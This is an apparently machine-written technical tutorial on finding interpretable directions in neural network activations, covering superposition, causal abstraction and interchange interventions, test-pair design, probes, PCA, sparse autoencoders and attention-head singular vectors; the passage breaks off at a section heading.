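# Finding interpretable directions in neural networks that do not line up with single neurons

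## Neurons, directions and subspaces

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Sometimes a single number represents a concept, but often the network spreads the concept over many numbers in fixed proportions. These proportions define a direction in the space of all the values the layer can take. Finding these directions, and checking that the network uses them, requires some vocabulary from linear algebra and a rough picture of how a language model works.

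### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. The vector for a given input, layer and token position is called an activation, or state. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, in the axes the network's code uses to store it.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A transformer consists of blocks, and block *i* updates the stream as

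r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from an attention layer and m⁽ⁱ⁾ from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has several attention heads, each of which brings in information from other token positions. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of that vector, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The coordinates of the longer vector are the MLP neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 blocks, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 MLP neurons per block.

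After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability to next tokens with higher logits. The difference between two logits, say for "are" and "is", therefore measures how much more probable the model makes one token than the other.

### Reading a state along another axis

A direction is a unit vector u in activation space. Its value for a state h is the projection of h onto it, u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + …, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Several directions span a subspace, and the number of independent directions is its dimension, k. A basis is a minimal set of directions that can describe every state. A rotation replaces one basis of perpendicular directions with another. It preserves all lengths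 and distances, so it neither adds nor destroys information.

Take an invented layer with two neurons, and four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | Projection onto (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular statement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural statement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Singular question | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plural question | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

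No threshold on either neuron separates plural from singular sentences. Neuron 2 is 0.8 for one plural sentence and 1.2 for a singular one, while neuron 1 is −1.0 for a plural sentence and 0 for a singular one. The value along the rotated axis (0.6, 0.8) is 1 for every plural sentence and 0 for every singular one. The perpendicular axis separates questions from statements equally well.

A smaller rotation is harder to detect by reading single neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-neuron network that computes the logical AND of two inputs after its weights have rotated them by 20 degrees. The first neuron is at 0.60 or more whenever the first input is true and at 0 or less whenever it is false, so anyone who reads only that neuron will conclude that it represents the first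 input. If it represented only the first input, the network would output "true" when run on (false, true) with the first neuron set to its value for (true, true). Instead, the network adds 0.60 and 0.94, subtracts its threshold of 1.8, gets −0.26 and outputs "false". Rotating the two-neuron state back by 20 degrees before making the replacement gives the right output in every case. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to learn such a rotation by gradient descent when the angle isn't known in advance.

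### Why concepts spread over neurons

The idea is older than deep learning. Hinton (1986) described representations in which two different mental images are alternative patterns of activity in the same group of units. Paul Smolensky expressed this in linear algebra in his 1986 chapter *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models* (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was then the current name for neural-network models of the mind). A pattern of activity is a linear combination of the unit vectors that stand for single neurons. One can therefore describe the same state by its neurons or by its patterns, and a change of basis converts one description into the other. The description by patterns may well be the meaningful one.

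Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match one clean feature. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. Their working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, was that features are directions. If features with values f₁, f₂, … have directions w₁, w₂, …, the network's activation vector is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

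The early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Later work found directions in language models for the truth of a statement, and showed that adding or subtracting a direction can steer what a model writes. The hypothesis is somewhat imprecise, though, because whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues concede. One awkward case is the days of the week, which language models place on a circle, and a circle needs a plane (k = 2) rather than a line.

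Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds the pigeonhole argument that, with more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect in full. The network had to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When all five features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two features in overlapping directions.

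The price is interference. Projecting the state onto w₁, for unit-length directions, gives

w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) + …

so every active feature whose direction overlaps with w₁ leaks into the reading. Five directions spread evenly over a plane stand 72 degrees apart, and a reading along one of them picks up 0.31 times the value of each neighbour and −0.81 times the value of each of the other two. If features are rarely active together, a ReLU with a slightly negative offset removes most of this, though it also shrinks the true values a little. A plain projection has no such filter. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the extreme case of two features that share one dimension: as the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.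 A noisy projection is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

However, a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Both neurons in the table above respond to number and to sentence type, but the layer holds only two concepts in two dimensions, and their directions are perpendicular. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of feature directions. The difference matters when choosing a method, because a rotation can completely separate perpendicular features but cannot make overlapping ones perpendicular.

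### Where the architecture fixes the axes

Whether it makes sense to ask what one neuron means depends on the part of the network. In the middle of an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the state before that function and rotating it back afterwards changes the result, so the neuron axes have a special role in the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

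The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, and layers read from it and write to it through full weight matrices. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to every matrix that touches it, and get a network with different coordinates but identical outputs. The vectors that the MLP and attention layers write into the stream can be rotated in the same way. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the stream of a 200-million-parameter model and found that the loss barely changed. They first simplified the model's normalisation step, which is the only operation on the stream that depends on the axes.

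Although the architecture leaves the axes of the residual stream free, training makes some of them special. In the same study, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. A randomly oriented representation would have spread those values across all the coordinates, and the extremes did vanish when the researchers viewed the stream in randomly rotated coordinates. They remained under the simplified normalisation, and further experiments gave strong evidence against rounding error as the cause. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the stored axes differently from all other directions. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain stochastic gradient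 descent instead, and the special axes did not appear.

### How much the neuron axes matter

Two results from 2026 put numbers on this, one for MLP neurons and one for the residual stream.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned the common belief that neurons are too tangled to serve as units of explanation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones as a circuit, and set everything outside the circuit to its average value. If the circuit is good, the logit difference remains when the rest of the network is averaged out (faithfulness near 1) and disappears when the circuit is averaged out (completeness near 0).

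About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 brought both scores close to perfect. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features (directions from a large learned dictionary, of which only a few are active at a time) were no smaller for the same quality. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

Earlier comparisons had favoured the learned dictionaries partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix, as its "neurons", although nothing fixes the axes there. Circuits built from these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of true MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to a better method for estimating each neuron's effect. Agreement in short template sentences is an easy case, and a circuit of 200 neurons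 is still far from an explanation that a person can read. But the result removes the presumption that an MLP layer needs a new basis before a compact mechanism can be found in it.

The results for the residual stream are more mixed. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models from six families, none larger than about 3 billion parameters. They paired each target, such as a neuron in another model or a linguistic property, with the single axis that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on fresh inputs. They did this with the model's own axes, randomly rotated axes, and the best rotation that gradient descent could find.

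The average correlation between models was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 for random rotations. The gap is tiny, but the native axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. For linguistic properties, their average advantage ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for sensory associations of words. In the Pythia models, which come with saved training checkpoints, the native axes' advantage in comparisons between two training runs of the same model was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it is learned.

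The best rotation did far better than either, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.78 on the linguistic properties. To test whether this advantage came only from the flexibility of fitting a separate rotation to each property, de Varda and colleagues fitted one shared rotation to all 16 tasks at once. No score changed by more than 0.015. In the residual stream, then, single neurons carry slightly more information than random directions do, but most of what a well-chosen direction can show does not appear in single neurons.

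Before claiming that a concept needs a rotation, one should compare the learned k-dimensional subspace with the best k neurons, chosen using the same training inputs, and score both on the same held-out inputs. Held-out inputs are essential because a learned direction can fit accidents of its training data. In Llama's residual stream, such a direction has 4,095 continuously adjustable parameters, whereas choosing one neuron means choosing among 4,096 options. Geiger and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2023, and their learned rotations did at least as well on both tasks as the best neuron-aligned alternative from an exhaustive search. In the residual stream, the comparison should also include a random rotation, to show how much of the neurons' score depends on their axes. For a claim about an MLP layer, the baseline should use the neurons inside the layer, since using the coordinates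 of its output would make almost any learned direction look necessary.

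## Stating the hypothesis and building the test pairs

Before scoring a direction, an experimenter has to state a hypothesis about what the network does with the direction's value. Suppose a network adds three small numbers, a + b + c. It might add a and b first, store the intermediate sum in some subspace, and add c later. It could also start with b + c or a + c, or add all three numbers in one step. The answer is the same in every case, so an experimenter cannot tell the order from the answers alone and has to change the stored sum inside the network to see whether the output changes to match.

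Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this task to introduce a method with three stages: write the hypothesis down as a causal model, look for a part of the network that matches each of its variables, and test the match by intervening. A causal model is a small explicit algorithm. It consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the others. The a + b model has three inputs, an intermediate variable P and an output O:

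P = a + b
O = P + c

In the b + c model, P = b + c and O = a + P. A neural network is also a causal model: its neurons are the variables and its weights determine the mechanisms. The same operations therefore apply to both the algorithm and the network.

### Interventions and swaps

An intervention replaces the mechanism of a variable with a constant. If one sets P to 9 while the a + b model processes (1, 2, 3), the output is 12 instead of 6. An interchange intervention, or swap, takes the constant from a run on another input. With base x = (1, 2, 3) and source s = (4, 5, 6), P is 9 in the source run, and the a + b model H predicts

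H with P ← P(s), run on x = (4 + 5) + 3 = 12

Making the same swap in the network requires an alignment. An alignment assigns to each variable of the causal model a part of the network, along with a function τ that translates the values of that part into values of the variable. The part that stands for P may be a set of neurons or a k-dimensional subspace. If the columns of a matrix R are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, and hₓ and hₛ are the states in the base and source runs, the swap changes the base state to

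h′ = hₓ + RRᵀ(hₛ − hₓ)

This replaces hₓ's component inside the subspace with hₛ's and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. For a single direction u, it reduces to hₓ + (u·hₛ − u·hₓ)u. The formula applies to any candidate subspace, whether or not distributed alignment search found it.

Suppose a two-neuron layer stores a + b along (0.6, 0.8) and c along (−0.8, 0.6), and the network outputs the sum of the two projections. The base input (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3) gives the state (−0.6, 4.2), and the source input (4, 5, 7) gives (−0.2, 11.4). Replacing the base's value along (0.6, 0.8) with the source's raises it from 3 to 9 and moves the state to (3, 9), so the network outputs 12, as the a + b model predicts. Swapping neuron 1 instead gives an output of 5.92, and swapping neuron 2 gives 16.08.

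### When a causal model describes a network

A causal model H is a constructive abstraction of a network N if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In symbols, for every input x and every intervention I ← i that the alignment can translate,

τ(N with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

In the invented layer, we can set the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) to 9, run the network and translate the result, which gives P = 9 and O = 12. We can also translate the base input first, set P to 9 in the a + b model and compute O, which is again 12.

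How people use the network fixes the translation of its inputs and outputs, but nobody knows in advance what a value in the subspace means. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the meaning of a value by the inputs that produce it. The value that occurs on (4, 5, 6) means 9, because the a + b model computes P = 9 on that input. If two inputs with different a + b produce the same value, that value would have two meanings, so the causal model is not an abstraction under that alignment. The definition gives no meaning to values that no input produces.

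Swaps therefore test a weaker condition than the full definition. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call this condition interchange abstraction and show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to values the network produces on some input. Even if every swap succeeds, the network may behave differently when someone pushes the state far along the direction, to a value that no input produces.

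The 2021 version of the theory did not cover directions because it gave each variable its own set of neurons. This rules out the invented layer, where both neurons carry both a + b and c. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues removed this restriction by allowing interventions that edit a mechanism instead of replacing it with a constant. The swap formula above is such an edit, since h′ still depends on the base state. Lorenz and Tull later formally defined distributed abstraction in two steps. First, a reversible change of variables, such as a rotation, turns the network into an equivalent model with new variables. Then an ordinary constructive or interchange abstraction connects this model to the causal model. The rotation only relabels the state, so the empirical claim is entirely in the second step.

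### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation for every pair of inputs. The usual score is the share of swaps that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[N's output after the swap = H's output after the swap]

The sum runs over all base–source pairs (x, s) in a set D, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The choice of D can affect the result as much as the network does.

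Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Defining such a measure means choosing how to compare two results, which interventions to try and how often, and which statistic summarises the comparisons. IIA checks whether outputs match exactly, uses the pairs in D, and takes the mean. Other choices can give a different impression. One of their examples approximates ordinary addition by a model that can only add multiples of ten. Rounding two numbers down before adding them gives a result that is ten too low whenever their last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10, while an exact-match score would be 55%.

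An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that the causal model could be mostly right or completely misleading. The 2021 paper avoided this problem by looking for the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeded in both directions, but a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different inputs to different causal models and report how many inputs they can cover at a given IIA. In a version of GPT-2 small (a 2019 language model from OpenAI) that they had fine-tuned on Boolean expressions, one combination of two models covered 88% of the 64 possible inputs at an IIA of 100%, while single models covered less than half. The method groups inputs by which swaps worked, so predicting what the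 network will do with a new input still requires an independent rule for deciding which group it belongs to.

The network's own mistakes also lower IIA. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals the network's accuracy on the task. For other pairs, a network that adds P and c wrongly in some cases will fail on swaps that create those cases, even if the hypothesis about P is correct. A network that is right 90% of the time will therefore usually score no more than about 90%, though it can score higher if the pairs happen to avoid the inputs it gets wrong.

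### Pairs that separate rival hypotheses

The 2021 paper uses the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) to illustrate how a swap works. As a test, the pair can't distinguish swapping a + b from swapping b + c, because the first predicts (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 and the second predicts 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If a′, b′ and c′ are the source numbers, swapping a + b adds (a′ − a) + (b′ − b) to the base answer, and swapping b + c adds (b′ − b) + (c′ − c). The two predictions agree whenever a and c change by the same amount, and here both rise by 3.

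With source (4, 5, 7), the predictions are 12 for a + b and 13 for b + c. That source still cannot separate b + c from a + c, which also predicts 13. To separate all three, the three numbers must change by different amounts. Source (4, 6, 8) gives 13 for a + b, 15 for b + c and 14 for a + c. The mistake is easy to make: the worked example in Pîslar and colleagues has base (4, 2, 8) and source (3, 9, 7), for which a + b and b + c both predict 20. (The paper gives 19, because it takes 3 + 9 to be 11.)

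The two prompts in a language model test pair often differ as little as possible. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses prompt pairs that contain all the facts needed for the answer, differ only in the instruction, line up token by token, and have opposite answers. Such pairs are good for finding where a network holds a piece of information, but they may not show what the network has done with it. For example, if a network adds a, b and c, and only a changes, from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 3), then swapping a, a + b, a + c or the whole sum should give 9 in every case, so the pair cannot distinguish between them. Only swapping b + c should give a different answer, 6.

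The difference between the prompts in a pair also determines what the test can find. In multiple-choice questions, the source prompt can have a different correct letter or different correct content. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses both kinds of change and notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give an algorithm for finding informative tests. It starts with a list of candidate causal models and repeatedly makes an intervention for which some of them predict different outputs. After each intervention, it drops the candidates that predicted the wrong output. It stops when no permitted intervention can separate those that remain. If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate predicts the same output as the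 true model for every permitted intervention. When there are only two possible outputs, telling C classes of candidates apart takes at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case. When the output is a sum that could be 13, 14 or 15, a single intervention can separate three classes.

The guarantee fails if none of the candidates is correct. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on. The algorithm could then certify a wrong model with no sign of an error, but 20 additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. Some random pairs are therefore worth keeping in a test, alongside those chosen to distinguish between the known candidates.

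### What a wrong hypothesis would score

Before running any swaps, one can calculate how often other behaviours would agree with the hypothesis by chance. The table gives these rates for the a + b model, with base and source drawn at random from all triples of numbers from 1 to 10.

| Network's output after the swap | Agreement with the a + b model |
|---|---|
| Sum with a + b taken from the source | 100% |
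| Base answer, unchanged | 6.7% |
| Sum with b + c taken from the source | 6.7% |
| Sum with a + c taken from the source | 6.7% |
| Sum with only a taken from the source | 10% |
| Source answer | 10% |
| Always 16 | 7.5% |

These floors are low because the sum can take many values, and they are much higher when there are only two possible answers. In a 2023 experiment on distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, (w = x) = (y = z). They balanced the two answers, so a constant answer would score 50%. In the first layer, a causal model that computes both equalities reached an IIA of 100% on the training pairs, while one that stores only the identity of w stayed near 50%. In the third layer both were close to 50%, so the swaps gave no evidence for either model there.

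Even when the two answers are equally common, the test pairs also need a balance between swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't. If 80% of the predicted answers equal the base answers, a direction that the network ignores scores 80%. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes this problem in a large collection of swaps. Before filtering, most swaps left the answer unchanged, except at certain combinations of layer and token position where the answer always changed. A majority guess would have done very well, so the researchers balanced the changed and unchanged cases.

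In the 2021 paper, a pair is impactful if the swap changes the causal model's output, and every set of examples counted as a success had to include at least one such pair. Pairs in which the answer should stay the same are also useful for detecting a subspace that carries more than the intended variable. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 1, 9), the sum a + b is 3 in both runs, so the answer should remain 6. If the subspace also carries c, the network will output 12. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes source inputs that change the correct answer and others that preserve it.

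A causal model in which P is the whole output passes every test of this kind, because a swap that carries over everything relevant to the output makes the network give the source run's output. When Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, the causal model in which P is the whole sum a + b + c scored 100% at every layer. That score doesn't show how the network adds, but the scores for partial sums were more informative. Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each number separately. In later layers, a + b scored higher than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use c while it processes b. None of the partial sums reached 100%, so the network does not appear to switch from separate numbers to a + b at one layer for all inputs.

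### Filtering and holding out

A test of how a network performs a task, such as addition, should use examples that the network gets right. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judged logical relations between sentences with 88% accuracy, and they ran swaps only on examples it had answered correctly. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same filter to pairs of photographs and their mirror images, keeping a pair only if the model correctly answers "left" or "right" for both images.

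This filter can miss errors on the input that a swap should imitate. Swapping a + b from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) should make the network behave as it does on (4, 5, 3), so the network also has to get 4 + 5 + 3 right. The results should also include the number of excluded pairs, because the conclusion holds only for the inputs that remain.

Splitting the pairs at random is a weak way to hold out data for a learned subspace. The addition task has only 1,000 inputs but a million ordered pairs. Pîslar and colleagues trained each alignment on 256,000 pairs, so each input appeared on average about 256 times as a base and 256 times as a source. A new pair would almost certainly combine two inputs already used in training. A stricter split sets some inputs aside before forming any pairs. For language models, it should also set aside whole templates, because a direction fitted to "1+2+3=" may depend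 on the position of the plus signs. Only a prompt with different wording, such as "the total of 1, 2 and 3 is", can reveal that dependence.

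## Candidate directions from activations alone

The swap formula works for any direction, so an experimenter has to decide which directions to try. Several methods can find candidates without an intervention. Most use a collection of activations, and one uses the network's weights. Some also need examples labelled with the concept, such as positive and negative reviews. The others look for structure without labels, and a person then has to work out what it means.

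### Class means, probes and discriminants

The simplest candidate is the difference of class means. If μ₊ is the average state over examples that have the concept and μ₋ the average over examples that lack it, then

d = μ₊ − μ₋

and the direction is d/‖d‖. This costs one forward pass per example and involves no training. A few dozen examples can be enough, since an average has little room to overfit. Its weakness is that d contains every average difference between the two groups. If the positive reviews are also longer, d partly represents length.

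A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. The usual version, logistic regression, estimates the probability that state h has the concept as

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is w/‖w‖. Training is cheap once the activations are on disk, but with 4,096 coordinates a probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 states, even a random one, so it usually needs a penalty on large weights. (A probe can also predict quantities, such as the cosine and sine of a number.)

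Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for the way the states vary within each class:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together around the class means. Multiplying by its inverse turns the direction away from axes along which states vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no linear classifier does better, and a probe with enough data converges to the same direction. Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates, and the estimate has no inverse unless there are more examples than coordinates. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the estimate's diagonal.

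These methods can disagree. For example, a hypothetical layer with two neurons might store sentiment s (1 for positive, −1 for negative) along (1, 0) and topic t (2 for films, −2 for restaurants) along (1, 1). Its state is then s(1, 0) + t(1, 1).

| Review | State | Mean difference (1, 0) | Probe (0.71, −0.71) | First principal component (0.75, 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.71 | 3.6 |
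| Negative, film | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.71 | 2.1 |
| Positive, restaurant | (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.71 | −2.1 |
| Negative, restaurant | (−3, −2) | −3 | −0.71 | −3.6 |

The positive states average (1, 0) and the negative ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference recovers exactly the direction in which the layer stores sentiment. But the negative film review scores higher along this direction than the positive restaurant review, so no threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. When classifying sentiment, topic is noise, and this noise is correlated because topic moves both neurons together. The probe cancels it by subtracting neuron 2, which carries only topic, from neuron 1. LDA with 0.1 added to the diagonal of Σ gives nearly the same direction, (0.72, −0.70).

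The mean difference does describe how to change sentiment. Subtracting 2 along (1, 0) turns the state of the positive film review into that of the negative one. The probe describes how to read sentiment, and moving the state along it has a side effect. With (3, 2) as the base state and (−3, −2) as the source, a swap along the probe direction gives (2, 3). This has the right sentiment, but neuron 2 has gone from 2 to 3, so the topic has changed too. A swap along the mean difference gives (−3, 2), which corresponds to an impossible sentiment of −5. No rotation solves the problem, because the layer's directions for sentiment and topic are not perpendicular. One would have to read along one direction, w, and write along another, d:

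h′ = hₓ + (w·hₛ − w·hₓ)d

With w = (1, −1) and d = (1, 0), this gives (1, 2), the state of a negative film review.

The mean difference isolates sentiment only because the example has equal numbers of each kind of review. If three quarters of the positive reviews were about films and three quarters of the negative ones about restaurants, the mean difference would become (0.89, 0.45), a mixture of sentiment and topic. The probe's direction would still separate the classes perfectly.

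### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. Its first component is the direction along which the states vary most,

u = the unit vector that maximises uᵀCu

where C is the covariance matrix of all the states. In the table, that direction separates films from restaurants, since topic causes most of the variation. K-means clustering makes the same mistake. With two clusters, it alternates between assigning each state to the nearer centre and moving each centre to the average of its states, and the candidate direction is the difference between the final centres. Here the centres are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), one for each topic.

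Both methods take little compute and work when the concept is the main thing that varies. An experimenter can arrange this, for example by writing prompts that differ only in sentiment, but the prompt design then provides the information that labels would have provided.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once, on the assumption that each state is a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. For a dictionary of F entries, the encoder computes how active each entry is, the decoder adds up the active entries, and training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

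fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)
ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖

The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder weights of entry i, bᵢ and c are learned offsets, and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long without changing the reconstruction. After training, dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ is the candidate direction and fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖ is its activation on state h. The encoder weights need not be parallel to dᵢ, because to measure entry i accurately the encoder has to correct for other entries whose directions overlap with dᵢ. The probe and the mean difference disagreed above for the same reason.

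The method needs no labels, but it does need a large sample of activations and a lot of computation. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead entries made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working entries.

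A dictionary may not have an entry that matches the concept an experimenter has in mind. It may split a broad concept into several narrower entries, or contain an entry that seems clear but consistently misses some cases. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) found in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* that existing SAEs had no usable entry for positive or negative emotion in some models, while methods that used labelled examples still detected it to some degree.

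Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their autoencoder had rediscovered the model's neurons. They took a random sample of entries from the 1-million-entry dictionary and correlated each entry's activation with that of every MLP neuron in every earlier layer. For 82% of the entries, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and when the researchers looked at a random set of these pairs, the neuron and the entry had almost nothing in common. They then compared 100 random entries with 100 random neurons by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe each one and use the description to predict activations on held-out text. The predictions were significantly better, on average, for the entries. The entries also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer when Claude 3 Opus rated how closely the activating text fitted the description.

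The correlations show that most entries do not match a single neuron, but a few neurons together might still reproduce one. The other two scores measure how easy a direction is to describe, not whether the network uses it. They also depend on how well people and models could describe neurons in 2024. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (one sign of a neuron's activation) had one main job. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job. Even so, that figure and the compact neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found weaken the case for training an SAE on an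 MLP layer before looking at its neurons.

### Directions from an attention head's weights

An attention head provides candidates before anyone has collected an activation. To decide how much the token with state r should attend to the token with state s, the head computes a score rᵀΩs, where Ω is the product of two of its weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes Ω as a sum of simple terms, so that

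rᵀΩs = Σ σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

The vectors uₖ are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors vₖ. A term is large only if r has a large projection onto uₖ and s has one onto vₖ, so each pair of vectors is a candidate for what the head responds to in the two tokens. The decomposition takes one calculation per head, and a single forward pass then shows which terms matter for a given prompt.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when such guesses are right. They proved that if a head learns to respond exactly when feature x is present in one token and feature y in the other, Ω ends up with a single pair of singular vectors:

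u ∝ Σₓ⁻¹x and v ∝ Σᵧ⁻¹y

Here Σₓ and Σᵧ describe how the features that can occur in each token are spread through the space. The formula has the same form as LDA's, so a singular vector is a direction for reading a feature. It matches the feature's own direction when the features are spread evenly in all directions. In a small trained model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75 when the features were arranged almost as unevenly as any the researchers found in GPT-2.

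In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so the evidence is indirect. If features and singular vectors align, a few terms of the sum should account for most of a head's attention. Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, typically one to four terms were enough to reproduce how much more a head attended to one token than to the others. This pattern developed during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors. The most important terms often had some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only the terms with the largest values can discard the important ones.

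This method can only find features that influence where a head attends. Each head also has a limited number of singular vectors (64 pairs in GPT-2 small). In the small trained model, some features shared directions when the head had to respond to more features than it had dimensions.

### One concept, several methods

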